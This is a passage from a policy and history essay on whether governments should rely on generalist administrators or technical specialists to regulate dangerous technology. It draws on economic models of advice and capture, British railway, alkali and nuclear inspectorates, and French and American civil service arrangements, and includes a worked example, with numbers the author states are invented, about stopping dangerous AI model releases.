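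Weber feared government by officials and wanted a parliament strong enough to investigate them, although people sometimes cite him in support of specialists. His reasoning also applies to generalists, because they control the files. Replacing generalists with specialists would make a minister less dependent on outsiders and possibly more dependent on the department.

Weber thought only businesses could know more than the bureaucracy, and only in their own field, because a firm that gets its facts wrong loses money and may close, while an official who gets a statistic wrong usually faces no penalty. When the state oversees an industry, the minister may therefore know less than the official, and the official less than the firm.

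### "On tap, not on top"

The slogan that experts should be "on tap, not on top" seems to have come from Ireland. The writer George William Russell used it in 1910 in *The Irish Homestead*, a farming co-operative paper, adding that experts were generally as ignorant as anyone else outside their own field. People often credit it to Winston Churchill, whose son attributed a version about scientists to him. Administrative Law Matters uses it to sum up Laski, but the footnote cites the American political scientist Marver Bernstein.

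By Fulton's time, specialists were using the phrase as a complaint. John Garrett, who worked in Fulton's consultancy group, recalled in the New Statesman that departments kept specialists to advise the mandarins, "a principle cynically known as" the expert on tap. He also said the service kept moving mandarins between posts because it believed knowing too much would cloud their judgement.

Under this division of labour, the expert answers questions, and someone else chooses the questions, writes the recommendation and makes the decision. This works when the person asking knows what to ask, but badly when only the expert would think of the danger, because nobody will ask about it. A specialist who may raise a problem unasked, and take it to the minister if colleagues ignore it, is still not in charge but can do much more than answer questions.

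The phrase also obscures the fact that voters can remove ministers but not generalist officials. Garrett quotes a *Daily Express* writer who said in 1968 that he would "far rather be ruled by" readers of Sophocles and Plato than by an electronics engineer or a nuclear physicist. In principle neither kind of official rules anybody, so the comparison didn't address Fulton's question.

Wilson gave a better reason for keeping officials out of public view. He argued that if Parliament and the press began asking officials for their personal views, ministers would stop trusting them and would want political appointees instead. This is a real drawback of letting specialists speak publicly, but it must be weighed against the risk that a minister quietly ignores them.

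### Officials who cannot check

A company may tell an official that its product passed every safety test. An official who can't run the tests or judge their quality has to accept the claim, reject it blindly or ask somebody else. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another who knows more and may want something different.

A partial remedy is to hire people to vouch for experts. Stephen Turner (2019) calls them "second order experts" and compares what they provide to the certificate people want from a termite exterminator. But certifiers compete for business and reputation, so the official has to decide which one to trust and now depends on the certifier instead of the expert.

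Scepticism helps a generalist somewhat. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if a seller can prove good news about a product and the buyer knows this, the buyer should treat silence as bad news. A generalist can apply the same rule to a company that leaves out a test result. The rule works only if the official knows that the company could have run the test, which takes some technical knowledge, but much less than running the test.

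### How advice loses information

Advice from someone who knows the facts can still be uninformative if that person wants a different outcome from the decider. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models an adviser who knows something the decider does not and can say anything without penalty. The decider can't check the advice but knows which way the adviser leans. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser can then convey only rough categories, and that there are fewer categories when the two people's aims differ more.

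Their standard case can be restated using a product's danger, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. A minister wants restrictions that match the danger exactly, and the adviser wants them 0.1 tighter. If the minister believed precise figures, an adviser who found a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. The minister would expect this and mark the figure down, so the adviser would exaggerate further, and precise figures would soon carry no information.

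The adviser and minister can sustain at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The minister sets restrictions at the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 wants restrictions of 0.4, which is equally far from both levels. Below 0.3 the adviser prefers the lower level and above it the higher one, so the adviser has no reason to misreport. If the gap between their aims reaches 0.25, they can't sustain even two messages, and the advice conveys no information.

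This result supports Sisson's preference for pliant officials more firmly than his own argument does. A minister can believe detailed advice from an adviser who shares the minister's goals. But a loyal adviser who knows little can't tell the minister much.

It also gives ministers a reason to delegate. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a decision-maker often does better by handing over the decision than by keeping it and relying on blurred advice. In the example above, if the minister's loss is the squared distance between the restrictions imposed and the ones the minister wanted, the average loss is about 0.031 when the minister decides and 0.01 when the adviser does. So a minister has good reason to let specialists with similar aims settle matters such as whether a firm must repeat a test.

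Crawford and Sobel assumed that the decision-maker could verify nothing, which is too pessimistic for much technical work. If a tester can repeat a result in front of someone competent, the minister doesn't have to trust the tester's motives. Judgements about how likely or how bad an accident would be are harder to demonstrate, so Crawford and Sobel's model probably fits them better.

### Why officials become experts

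In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), Sean Gailmard and John Patty model why an official would make the effort to learn a subject. They assume the knowledge is useful inside government but worth little to other employers, so officials who don't care about the policy ("slackers") never acquire it. Those who do care ("zealots") will acquire it if the legislature gives them enough discretion to use it and their jobs are secure enough to make the effort worthwhile.

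If the model is right, rapid postings interrupt officials' learning and also discourage it. An official who expects to leave in two years, and whose advice someone else will rewrite, has little reason to master the subject, and more courses wouldn't change that.

The drawback of Gailmard and Patty's solution is that the people who learn most are the ones who care most, and their aims may differ from the minister's. If they do, by Crawford and Sobel's reasoning, the minister gets a better-informed adviser whose advice is harder to trust. A government can reduce this conflict by choosing experts who share its aims, but it will have to choose again after an election.

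The model also fits some kinds of knowledge better than others. Knowing how a benefits system works is worth little outside government, but AI companies pay a great deal for people who can test AI systems. A state can hire these people already trained, so its main difficulty may be keeping them.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), Bernstein, whom Administrative Law Matters cites for "on tap, not on top", described it as a kind of ageing. In his account, a public campaign creates the agency, and then the public loses interest. The agency still deals with the industry every day and gradually comes to protect it.

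George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation themselves, for example to keep out competitors. A rule that favours an industry may be worth millions to each firm and cost each consumer a few pence, so the firms organise and lobby while consumers hardly notice.

A regulator can also be captured without lobbying, either because it depends on the industry for information or because its staff come to see the world as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak called the second "cultural capture" and argued that officials tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or meet often. An engineer who trained with a firm's engineers may share their sense of which risks are normal, even without the prospect of a job there.

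Specialists are probably more prone to capture because they share the industry's outlook, and generalists because they depend on the industry for information. A generalist who knows nobody in the industry may still repeat its claims because they have no way to check them. Hiring outsiders therefore doesn't remove the risk of capture, and may increase it if they can't evaluate what the industry tells them.

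Regulatory capture is also hard to distinguish from sound judgement. When a regulator's engineers agree with a company that a design is safe, they may be right, or they may have absorbed the company's assumptions. Someone with no technical knowledge can't tell which from the agreement alone. A second group of specialists, with different careers and a different employer, has a better chance.

### Knowing enough to ask

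In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work of a field, from "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about it competently with those who do. Interactional expertise falls between a layperson's knowledge and a practitioner's. People gain it by talking with practitioners over a long time, and can't gain it from reading alone.

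Harry Collins tested the idea on himself after decades of studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. He and one of these physicists answered the same written questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which of the two was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins. In related experiments, colour-blind people, who had heard others talk about colour all their lives, passed fairly well as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch were much worse at passing as people who had it, presumably because they had rarely heard anyone discuss it.

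This is close to what the Fulton Committee wanted from an administrator in a technical department. Such an administrator could ask why a test left out an obvious case, or notice two advisers using a word differently. This is also a more realistic aim than full mastery. Willard considers it unsatisfactory to answer individuals' dependence on experts by demanding that they master complex fields. He adds that deferring to authority is usually rational but tends to close off debate. An adviser who can question experts keeps some of that debate open.

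Collins's evidence is limited because it shows that he could talk like a physicist, but not that he could catch one who was hiding something. His method also took years, so officials who change posts every two years cannot use it. Immersion in a field's conversation is one way people pick up its assumptions, so an adviser who learns mainly from the firms may be captured by them while becoming fluent.

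An adviser with this sort of knowledge can help in dealing with specialists as well as companies. In Civil Service World's *We're all in this together*, an official with experience of the health service welcomed professional standards and thought the old generalist way of working was less reliable. But the official also warned that staff can be too deferential to some professions and dismissive of others.

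### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses invented figures to show how finding a danger and acting on it combine. Developers release 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous.

In a hypothetical case with 10 dangerous releases, a generalist who can't test models relies on the developers, who disclose half of the dangers. The generalist acts on every disclosure and stops 5 releases. A specialist who tests the models finds 9 of the dangers but acts on only two thirds of them, perhaps because of sympathy with the developers or a lack of skill in getting government to move. The specialist therefore finds 4 more dangers than the generalist learns about, but stops only 1 more release.

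If the specialist instead reports to a separate decider who acts on nine tenths of the findings, together they stop about 8. If the decider acts on only half, they stop 4 or 5, no better than the generalist did without any tests. The decider must act on more than two thirds of the findings for the pair to beat the specialist working alone, and on more than five ninths to beat the generalist.

False alarms complicate the comparison. Suppose the specialist's tests also wrongly flag 9 of the 90 safe models, and nobody can tell these from the 9 dangerous models the tests correctly flag. The developers' disclosures contain no false alarms.

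| Arrangement | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist relying on developers | 5 | 0 |
| Specialist who acts on two thirds of findings | 6 | 6 |
| Specialist with a decider who acts on nine tenths | about 8 | about 8 |
| Specialist with a decider who acts on half | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |

The active decider now stops about three more dangerous releases than the generalist, but also blocks about eight more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about two and a half times as much harm as blocking a safe one. This is clearly true of a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, but it may not be true of one that sometimes gives bad legal advice.

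The cautious specialist might also look better than before. If most of the findings the specialist dropped were false alarms, acting on only two thirds of all findings was good judgement. Asking for a second test before acting could also be good judgement. If that test cleared two thirds of the false alarms and none of the real dangers, the active decider would still stop about 8 dangerous releases and block fewer than 3 safe ones.

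The rarer dangerous releases are, the larger the share of warnings that are false. If only 1 release in 100 were dangerous, the same tests would produce about eleven false alarms for every real one. A decider who had seen ten warnings prove false might well ignore the eleventh, so the share of findings a decider follows depends partly on how good the tests are.

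## What historians found about Britain's technical inspectors

From 1840, British governments hired engineers and scientists to inspect dangerous technology, while generalists came to hold the top posts in the departments above them. Historians have rated these inspectors highly. *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (Bartrip, 1982) quotes Oliver MacDonagh calling the appointment of inspectors "a step of immense, if unforeseen, consequences". Henry Parris, who disagreed with MacDonagh on much else, thought inspectors had played a leading part in developing their own powers. The railway inspectors fit that description poorly, because they spent decades asking companies for changes they could not order.

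### Railway inspectors and the Armagh crash

The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* allowed the Board of Trade, the department that dealt with commerce, to appoint inspectors. They could enter any railway at a reasonable time and examine its stations, engines and carriages. The Board could not appoint anyone who had been a director of a railway company, or held a paid post in one, within the past year. This early restriction on moving from an industry to its regulator meant that the Board had to find engineers outside the railways.

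Britain recruited railway inspectors from the army. According to the LMS Society, a railway history group, the first inspector was Sir Frederick Smith of the Royal Engineers, and the last from that corps retired in 1988. The state had already trained these officers, and they didn't depend on railway companies for their careers.

Britain's railway inspectors were military engineers, and they sometimes knew less about railway structures than the people who built them. In June 1846 the inspector-general, Charles Pasley, approved a new line from Edinburgh to Berwick. In September heavy rain put nineteen miles of it out of use. Three years later another inspector refused to pass a viaduct over the Trent at Torksey because he distrusted its new girder design. The Institution of Civil Engineers sided with the designer, and the inspectorate gave way under the threat of a parliamentary inquiry. The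 Board of Trade later said that inspectors should check designs against rules the profession already accepted and not take responsibility for novel ones. This was a sensible way to avoid losing disputes with better engineers, but it meant that inspectors had the least say over untried designs.

They also had little power over a railway once it was running. From 1842 the Board could postpone the opening of an unsafe line, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015). After the opening, inspectors could investigate and make recommendations. Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* let them summon and question railway staff, but barred them from exercising "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company".

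The inspectors mainly wanted railway companies to adopt interlocking, continuous brakes and the block system. Interlocking linked points and signals so that a signalman could not set them in conflict. Continuous brakes, controlled from the engine, acted on the whole train. The block system kept a train out of a section of track until the previous one had left it. Many companies instead waited a few minutes between trains, but as early as 1856 one inspector, Captain Tyler, reported after an accident that a five-minute interval was "inadequate to secure the public safety".

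Ministers left the companies alone on the grounds that if the state interfered, railway directors would no longer feel responsible for safety. An MP named Bentinck called this the "great stock-in-trade" argument in an 1865 debate recorded in Hansard. Some inspectors agreed with it, so ministers were not simply overruling a united body of experts. In 1867 eight people died at a junction that the company had left unaltered after a fatal accident five years earlier, although Tyler had urged improvements. His colleague William Yolland wanted the Board to have power to order such changes, but Tyler did not, because he thought the companies alone should be responsible for their passengers.

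On 12 June 1889 an excursion train full of Sunday school children stalled near the top of a long slope outside Armagh. The clerk in charge decided to divide the train and take it on in two parts. The rear ten carriages ran back down the hill for a mile and a half and hit the next train, which had left about twenty minutes after the first. About eighty people died.

Major-General Hutchinson of the Royal Engineers investigated the Armagh train disaster. His report, reproduced in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002), shows what a technically trained inspector could do. He assembled a similar train, loaded it with nearly forty tons to represent the passengers, and sent it up the slope behind the same engine. With an experienced driver, it reached the top easily. He then uncoupled the front of the train and found that the hand brake in the rear carriage held the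 other nine even when the front part bumped into them. He concluded that somebody had failed to apply that brake properly or had meddled with it, and he held the clerk most responsible.

Hutchinson examined the train's brakes as well as the clerk's actions. The train had a vacuum brake that worked only while the engine was attached, so dividing the train released it. Dividing a train with an automatic brake disconnects the brake pipe, which applies the brakes. He wrote that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the crash. The block system would have kept the second train at the platform and made the collision less severe, but the line had opened in 1864, before the Board required that system on new lines.

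Six days after the crash, the President of the Board of Trade, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, told MPs he would consider legislation if Hutchinson's report pointed to the brakes (Hansard for 18 June). By mid-July he had confirmed that the company used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles and had no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements. He also said, in a reply recorded in Hansard, that the Board could not even make the company put a guard's brake van at the back of every train. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August, twelve years to the day after the Board had sent the companies a circular about brakes, and let the Board order them to adopt all three measures.

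The inspectors were no more expert in 1889 than in 1888. They had already noticed the hazard, could check the companies' practices for themselves, and published what they found, but they could not get reluctant companies to act. Putting an engineer in charge of the Board might have helped, though Tyler's view of the companies' responsibility is a reason not to assume so.

Parliament also responded much faster to the deaths of passengers than to those of railway workers. It changed the law within eleven weeks of the deaths of eighty passengers, many of them children. Inspectors gained powers to investigate accidents to staff only in 1900, although the Office of Rail and Road puts the number of railway workers killed in 1874 alone at 788.

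### The chemists and the acid gas

The alkali inspectors started with a stronger law. Alkali works made soda from salt for glassmakers and soap makers, usually by the Leblanc process, which gave off hydrogen chloride, an acid gas that killed trees and crops. By the 1850s the works were releasing about 115,000 tons of it a year, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*. Landowners who sued usually lost, since they could rarely prove whose gas had done the damage. They lobbied Parliament instead, and the Alkali Act of 1863 required every works to condense at least 95 percent of the gas. At 1850s emission levels, that would still have let nearly 6,000 tons a year escape.

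The Board of Trade appointed Robert Angus Smith, a consulting chemist who had been publishing on the chemistry of air since 1847. After an argument with the Treasury, it also appointed four sub-inspectors. Nobody had enforced a limit like this before, so Smith had to invent the procedures. He insisted on chemical analysis that would stand up in court. The five men could visit each works only occasionally, so a manager could release gas between visits. Alfred Fletcher, one of the sub-inspectors, built a device that sampled the air in a flue for days at a time, and the inspectors sealed it so that nobody at the works could tamper with it.

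An official without scientific training probably could not have done this job, because few works employed a qualified chemist and the inspectors often explained to owners how to run their plant. This helped the inspectors win co-operation, but it also made them advisers to the firms they policed. In *Green Crusaders or Captives of Industry*, Garwood argues that arbitrating between industry and the environment strained Smith's and Fletcher's ideals of scientific neutrality, and that both men used a lot of discretion in enforcing the law.

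Older histories treat the alkali inspectorate as a success. In *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890*, Hawes (1995) noticed that these histories relied heavily on the inspectors' own annual reports, so he used council minutes and newspapers from the Lancashire town instead. He found that the inspectors eventually limited the acid gas but had much less success with hydrogen sulphide, which smells of rotten eggs.

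The first success had made the second problem worse, because firms poured much of the condensed acid into the local brook, where it met liquid draining from huge heaps of sulphurous waste. The mixture gave off hydrogen sulphide that people could smell up to eight miles away. The town's medical officer, Robert McNicoll, thought it was making infants ill. In 1877 the manufacturers agreed to stop using the brook as a drain, but by 1880 the amount of acid had gradually returned to its old level.

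By 1882 Smith had lost patience. He wrote to the manufacturers that recovering the sulphur was urgent, and reported that they must either face legal compulsion or get more time. He died in 1884 without having made them act, and his successor, Fletcher, moved more slowly. In 1890 only two firms in the town were using the best available method of recovery. Hawes attributes much of the later improvement to the decline of the Leblanc process, which was losing out to a cheaper process.

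These were the same inspectors, with the same training, so their knowledge of chemistry can't explain why they controlled one gas and not the other. The acid gas had a cheap remedy, which a manufacturer had invented in 1836, and the trade had agreed to the 95 percent limit before Parliament debated it. Sulphur recovery was expensive and unreliable, the trade was in a slump, and inspectors could not easily show which firm was responsible for drainage from a decades-old heap. Smith's superiors at the Local Government Board, which by then oversaw the inspectorate, also disregarded his opinion at important moments, although he had better access than most specialists. Under an Act of 1874, the chief inspector reported directly to the permanent secretary, the board's top official, according to Grace's Guide's *Alkali Acts*.

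Smith was also sometimes wrong about how to enforce the law. The council wanted an inspector living in the town, because it believed firms were releasing gas at night when Fletcher was at home in Liverpool. Smith objected that an inspector's job was to spread good working methods, not to lie in wait for offenders. The Local Government Board sent one anyway, and the council considered him a success. Smith knew far more chemistry than the councillors, but that knowledge could not tell him whether factory owners were cheating at night.

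### Too few nuclear inspectors

In 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's site in Cumbria. The website History of Occupational Safety and Health calls it the worst nuclear accident in British history. The fire led to an inquiry under Sir Alexander Fleck and, in 1959, to an Act that required nuclear sites to be licensed and created a Nuclear Installations Inspectorate to run the system. An inspector who can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it is in a much better position than Hutchinson was. The inspectorate's harder problem was finding enough people.

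In 1972 candidates for the inspectorate normally needed a first- or second-class honours degree in science or engineering, or membership of a professional institution, according to a minister (Hansard, 1972). Pay ranged from £2,910 to £3,760 a year, and the inspectorate had 66 professional staff. By early 1980 it employed 30 physicists and 57 engineers (Hansard, 1980).

The inspectorate still could not recruit enough people. A competition at the end of 1979 to fill 22 vacancies produced five successful candidates. The average inspector was 46, and 22 inspectors would reach the minimum retirement age within five years. If the vacancies were on top of the staff in post, about a fifth of the jobs were empty. The minister said that the inspectorate could still carry out its "essential functions" (Hansard). In late 1987, after thirteen inspectors had joined that year, it was still twelve short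 of its planned number.

The shortage continued through several reorganisations. The deputy head of the successor body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, told Leftly that the office was "running just to stand still" even with a "massive" recruitment programme (*The reactors are coming but the nuclear inspectors are going*). Three years earlier, 60 percent of its 220 technical staff had been over 57.

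The railway inspectorate could recruit engineers from an army corps. But nobody outside the nuclear industry was training many reactor specialists, so the state had to compete for them with the organisations it was regulating. A rule like the one in the 1840 Act, which barred people from becoming inspectors until a year after they left the industry, would probably have made the shortage worse.

By the 1980s the nuclear inspectors belonged to the Health and Safety Executive. John Rimington, a generalist, came from Whitehall in 1981 to run its safety policy division and later became its director-general. In *Health and Safety*, published by the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, he recalled that he had "no apparent qualifications" and that MPs asked questions about this both times he was appointed. The shortage of inspectors began before his appointment, and a physicist in the same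 post would have faced the same pay scales, though the MPs' suspicion is understandable.

### Edgerton's expert state

The historian David Edgerton thinks the amateur British civil service is largely a myth. If he is right, the three inspectorates, with a few dozen or a few hundred staff, may not have been exceptions. In *Liberal Militarism and the British State* (1991), Edgerton argued that Britain's way of fighting wars relied on technology, and that creating this technology "required a technically expert state machine". He developed the argument in *Warfare State* (2005), describing a state that paid for a powerful arms industry and employed large numbers of scientists and engineers to run it.

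Edgerton thought historians had missed this because they were looking at the welfare state. The balance between welfare and military spending did not return to its 1932 level until 1970, according to Logos' *Warfare State*, a review of his book. In *The might of the military tendency* (Richards, 2005), Edgerton said that British historians were more interested in policy, biography and parties than in what was actually happening in government departments. His example was the post-war Ministry of Supply, which bought weapons and had great influence over research. Clement Attlee, the Prime Minister, regarded it as "purely administrative" and gave it to second-rank ministers.

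Edgerton also notes that many of the people who told the story of the amateur state were scientists or admirers of science. They included the physicist Patrick Blackett and the novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist and argued that literary people ran Britain without understanding science. These writers wanted technical experts to have more power, and blaming Britain's decline on its neglect of engineers supported the case for putting engineers in charge. Edgerton calls their accounts of the past "anti-history".

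He makes the same objection to the Fulton Committee's complaint about the low status of specialists. According to Logos, he points out that the committee failed to notice how closely specialists and generalists already worked together at the Ministry of Technology, and that the Polaris nuclear submarine project "mingled administrators with professionals". This agrees with what Lord Shackleton told the Lords in 1968 about parts of the technology ministry and the Navy Department.

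Edgerton is persuasive about how many experts there were, but it is harder to infer from their number who made the decisions. Fulton's committee knew that specialists far outnumbered administrators and complained that the administrators dominated anyway, so the same headcount fits both accounts. To choose between them, a historian has to find disputes between the two groups and see who won. Polaris is better evidence than a headcount because it shows how people worked, although people can work together for years without having an equal say in the budget.

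Edgerton's attack on the technocrats' motives also has limits, because people who would benefit from a complaint may still be right. Baroness Sharp, who had nothing to gain, made a similar complaint. Edgerton told Richards that Snow's success in literature and government refuted Snow's thesis, but one man's career is not enough evidence to settle a claim about a whole governing class.

The military evidence may also apply poorly to regulation. When the state employs an engineer to build a submarine, both the engineer and the minister want it to work. An inspector wants a company to spend money it would rather keep, and needs backing from above to make it do so. The warfare state could therefore have been full of influential experts while the Board of Trade's inspectors had to wait for a disaster to get that backing.

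### Concorde and the gas-cooled reactor

A state that listens to its engineers can also make expensive mistakes. In *Two British Errors* (1977), the economist David Henderson examined Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain developed with France, and the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a British design that the government chose in the 1960s for its second generation of nuclear power stations. He estimated that the two projects lost billions of pounds, and asked how the government had made these errors and persisted in them.

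The engineers were competent. Concorde could cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound, and it flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. But that didn't mean airlines would buy it, and only the two countries' national carriers did. People who have spent years on a difficult machine are likely to want it finished, and are not the best judges of whether anyone needs it. Laski's warning about experts who discount evidence from outside their field fits this case fairly well.

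Henderson, however, mostly blamed the administrators' secrecy and frequent moves between posts. Because departments kept their forecasts and reasoning secret, outside economists and engineers could not point out weak assumptions. Large projects take a decade or more, so the officials who recommended one had usually moved on before the results were known. At two or three years a post, someone who backed a reactor in 1965 would have been in their fourth or fifth job by 1975. They did not learn from the mistake or have to explain it, and their successors inherited a project that was hard to abandon because so much had already been spent on it.

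Both sides of the debate over generalists and specialists can cite Henderson's analysis. Enthusiastic specialists gave the projects momentum, and generalists who kept changing jobs were poorly placed to stop them. But an economist, another kind of specialist, was the person most likely to have caught the error, given access to the figures and a reason to be sceptical. The government employed very few economists when it signed the Concorde agreement with France in 1962. The analysis therefore supports publishing forecasts, and having a second set of experts with no stake in the project, more than it supports putting generalists over engineers.

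It does not show that open government would have stopped either project. Ministers could have read a very bad forecast and carried on, because Concorde was also a treaty commitment to France and they had their own reasons for wanting a British reactor.

### Few cases and no comparison group

Historians know about these episodes because something went wrong or because officials left good records, and often both. *They Meant Well*, a book about failed government projects, covers nuclear power, Concorde, the R.101 airship and a scheme to grow groundnuts. The submarines and aircraft Edgerton describes would suggest that the British state could build things, but a reader who knew only books about failures might conclude that it could not build anything.

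The inspectorates are also a selected sample. To judge what inspectors achieved, it would help to compare them with a dangerous technology that had none. Factory steam boilers had almost no inspection. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, quotes a complaint, made after a boiler exploded and crushed eight children, that boilers were "left without any inspection whatever". But boilers differ from railways, which had inspectors, in so many ways that a gap in accident rates would be weak evidence of what inspectors achieved, and no evidence of whether they should be engineers.

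*The Board of Trade and the regulatory state* (2024) takes a more systematic approach, assessing how the department changed between 1815 and 1914 on six dimensions, including its independence and how far Parliament delegated rule-making to it. This measures a regulator's growth more clearly than a narrative does, but it still covers only one department. McLean (2004) subtitled his chapter on the history of British regulation "Three Case Studies in Search of a Theory", and much of this literature also consists of case studies without a general theory.

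The most useful comparisons are within a single inspectorate, where the staff stayed much the same and something else changed, such as the railway inspectors before and after 1889 or the alkali inspectors dealing with two different gases. These comparisons are fairly good evidence that legal powers, cheap remedies and support from superiors matter a great deal once competent inspectors are in place. They can't show how much the inspectors' training mattered, because it did not vary.

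Coal mining provides the closest case to a direct comparison between generalist and specialist inspectors. The first mines inspector, Hugh Tremenheere, who started work in 1843, was a barrister. From 1850 the government appointed men with mining experience, but Parliament changed the job at the same time, which makes the two harder to compare. Tremenheere had reported mainly on the condition of the miners, while the new inspectors had to go underground and judge whether the pits were safe.

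## How other countries divide power between administrators and experts

Officials' training varies far more between countries than it did within Britain's inspectorates. France appoints engineers to senior government posts and the United States hires people for particular jobs, while India and Singapore each have a small, elite service of generalists.

| Country | Who gets in | How careers run | Who reaches the top | Who regulates dangerous technology |
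|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Top graduates of a few competitive schools | Inside a corps, often with spells in industry | Members of the leading corps, including engineers | An independent nuclear authority with state engineers in senior posts |
| United States | People qualified for a defined post | Mostly inside one agency or profession | Political appointees, many from outside government | Specialist agencies under appointed heads |
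| India | High scorers in a general examination | Between districts, states and unrelated ministries | Mostly the generalist service | Scientists in nuclear power, generalists in some other fields |
| Singapore | Able students, many on state scholarships | Planned moves between ministries and agencies | The generalist service | Specialist units inside ministries and agencies |

### Engineers at the top in France

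A French corps is a body of officials who have the same training and remain members whatever job they do. Louis XVI created four posts of inspector of mines in 1781, according to the encyclopedia article *Corps des Mines*, and France's first school of mines followed in 1783. A contemporary wrote that the school should train engineers and inspectors who were also physicists, metallurgists, geologists and "good managers". In 1968, the Fulton Committee sought the same combination of technical and managerial skills in Britain.

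The main route into the Corps des mines is through the École polytechnique, which dates from 1794 and selects its students by a hard examination in mathematics and science. The corps takes roughly twenty people a year and trains them further, partly through long placements in companies. Its members may then inspect factories, run part of a ministry, advise a minister or manage a state company. Mining is now a small part of their work. UNIPEF (1969), an association of state engineers, wrote in its bulletin that the corps's duties already had only a very distant connection with those of the nineteenth century.

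The benefit is that the person who signs the decision can often follow the engineers' argument. In the 1960s France's Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep building its own gas-cooled reactor, while engineers at Électricité de France (EDF), the state power company, preferred an American water-cooled design. The government chose the American design in 1969, four years after Britain had committed to the advanced gas-cooled reactor that Henderson counted among its great errors. But engineers argued on both sides in France, so their training didn't settle the dispute. It probably helped that EDF, as the customer, had its own engineers who could challenge the designers.

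Concorde suggests that technical expertise at the top of government does not always prevent expensive mistakes. France, Britain's equal partner in the project, had engineers much closer to the centre of government than Britain did, yet it made the same mistake.

### What Fulton's committee saw in France

Members of the Fulton Committee visited France and published their impressions in an appendix to the 1968 report. Lord Gladwyn summarised them in a Lords speech recorded in Hansard. The visitors were struck by the youth of many very senior French officials. A young man might work close to ministers, then move to a management job, perhaps outside the civil service. Because older officials had other jobs to move to, posts near ministers kept opening up for younger ones.

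The committee also noticed that members of these elites could be arrogant. Gladwyn said he would prefer arrogance to inefficiency if he had to choose. The Spectator (1968) found the committee's position awkward because it admired the professionalism of a service it called "extremely elitist" while proposing to make the British service more egalitarian.

These are visitors' impressions, and a committee that already wanted more professional administrators was likely to view the French system favourably. French officials were less content. In July 1968, a month after Fulton reported, René Mayer, a chief engineer in the roads and bridges corps, published an attack on his own administration. *L'Administration française* (Mayer, 1968) described it as a mixture of extreme centralisation and feudal compartments, like French society under the medieval king Philip the Fair. On his account, France had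 internal divisions too, as Britain did with its separate hierarchies for administrators and specialists.

Foreigners also admired the British system, and not only the French. Lord Simey reported that Americans had sometimes recommended creating an equivalent of the British Administrative Class (Fulton Committee). Reformers in each country seem to have been more aware of the faults in their own system than of those in other countries' systems.

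### One corps on both sides of the table

The main objection to the French system is that one small corps supplies both the regulator and the industry. Pierre Guillaumat, a mines engineer, ran the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s and later chaired EDF. André-Claude Lacoste, from the same corps, headed the government's nuclear safety directorate and, from 2006, its independent successor, ASN (World Nuclear News' *France's new safety authority begins work*).

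Younger members also move between industry and the regulator. The World Policy Conference speaker biography *Hermine Durand* describes a mines engineer who supervised nuclear maintenance at EDF in 2014 and later headed the ASN division that regulates nuclear safety in south-western France. The EDF job was short and may have been part of her training. Such careers are useful because an inspector who has worked in maintenance knows where people cut corners, but the same experience could lead to regulatory capture.

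A scandal over reactor steel gives some evidence on whether this happened. Inquiries that began with a new reactor at Flamanville found weaknesses in about 400 large forgings, some dating back to 1965, from a factory that belonged to the nuclear company Areva. In October 2016, while checks were under way, 20 of France's 58 reactors were offline, according to WordDisk's *Autorité de sûreté nucléaire*. A regulator that simply served the industry would hardly have let this happen. But the factory had concealed files, which reached the French regulator, ASN, only after Areva changed the management. ASN was therefore effective at getting action despite doing badly at noticing the problem, though inspectors from any background might have missed files that a manufacturer was hiding.

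France relies partly on rules to manage conflicts of interest. In 2022, its nuclear regulator, ASN, reported that public health law required about sixty people connected with it to declare their interests. Its inspectors must also have a technical qualification and a minimum of experience. But its expert advisory committees may include people from companies that hold nuclear licences (ASN).

Until recently, a separate public institute did much of the technical assessment that ASN relied on. A law of May 2024 merged the two into a new authority, ASNR, which combines inspection, expert assessment and research. The merger gives decision-makers easier access to expertise, but it also removes a separately employed group of specialists who were well placed to say that the regulator was wrong. The law's title refers to the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry, so legislators evidently had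 aims besides independence.

### Defined posts and appointed outsiders in the United States

When the US Congress began replacing patronage with examinations in 1883, it differed from Macaulay in wanting practical tests of fitness for the work and letting people enter at any level. Under the system that grew from this, an agency describes a post's duties, sets its grade and required qualifications, and looks for someone who fits. A metallurgist joins as a metallurgist and can rise to run a division without transferring to a class of administrators.

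This gave American agencies deep technical staffs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, where CAISI now sits, had physicists who shared Nobel prizes in 1997, 2001, 2005 and 2012. The aviation and drug regulators also built up large specialist staffs, though their records are mixed. While the Nobel prizes are good evidence that a government laboratory can attract outstanding scientists, they are very little evidence that it can compel a reluctant company to act.

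The federal government used experts before it adopted merit hiring in 1883. The Civil Service Journal, a magazine for federal officials, traced the practice to 1832, when a committee at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia was studying steam boiler explosions. Congress created a steamboat inspection service twenty years later, when patronage still filled most federal jobs. Merit hiring therefore can't fully explain America's specialist agencies.

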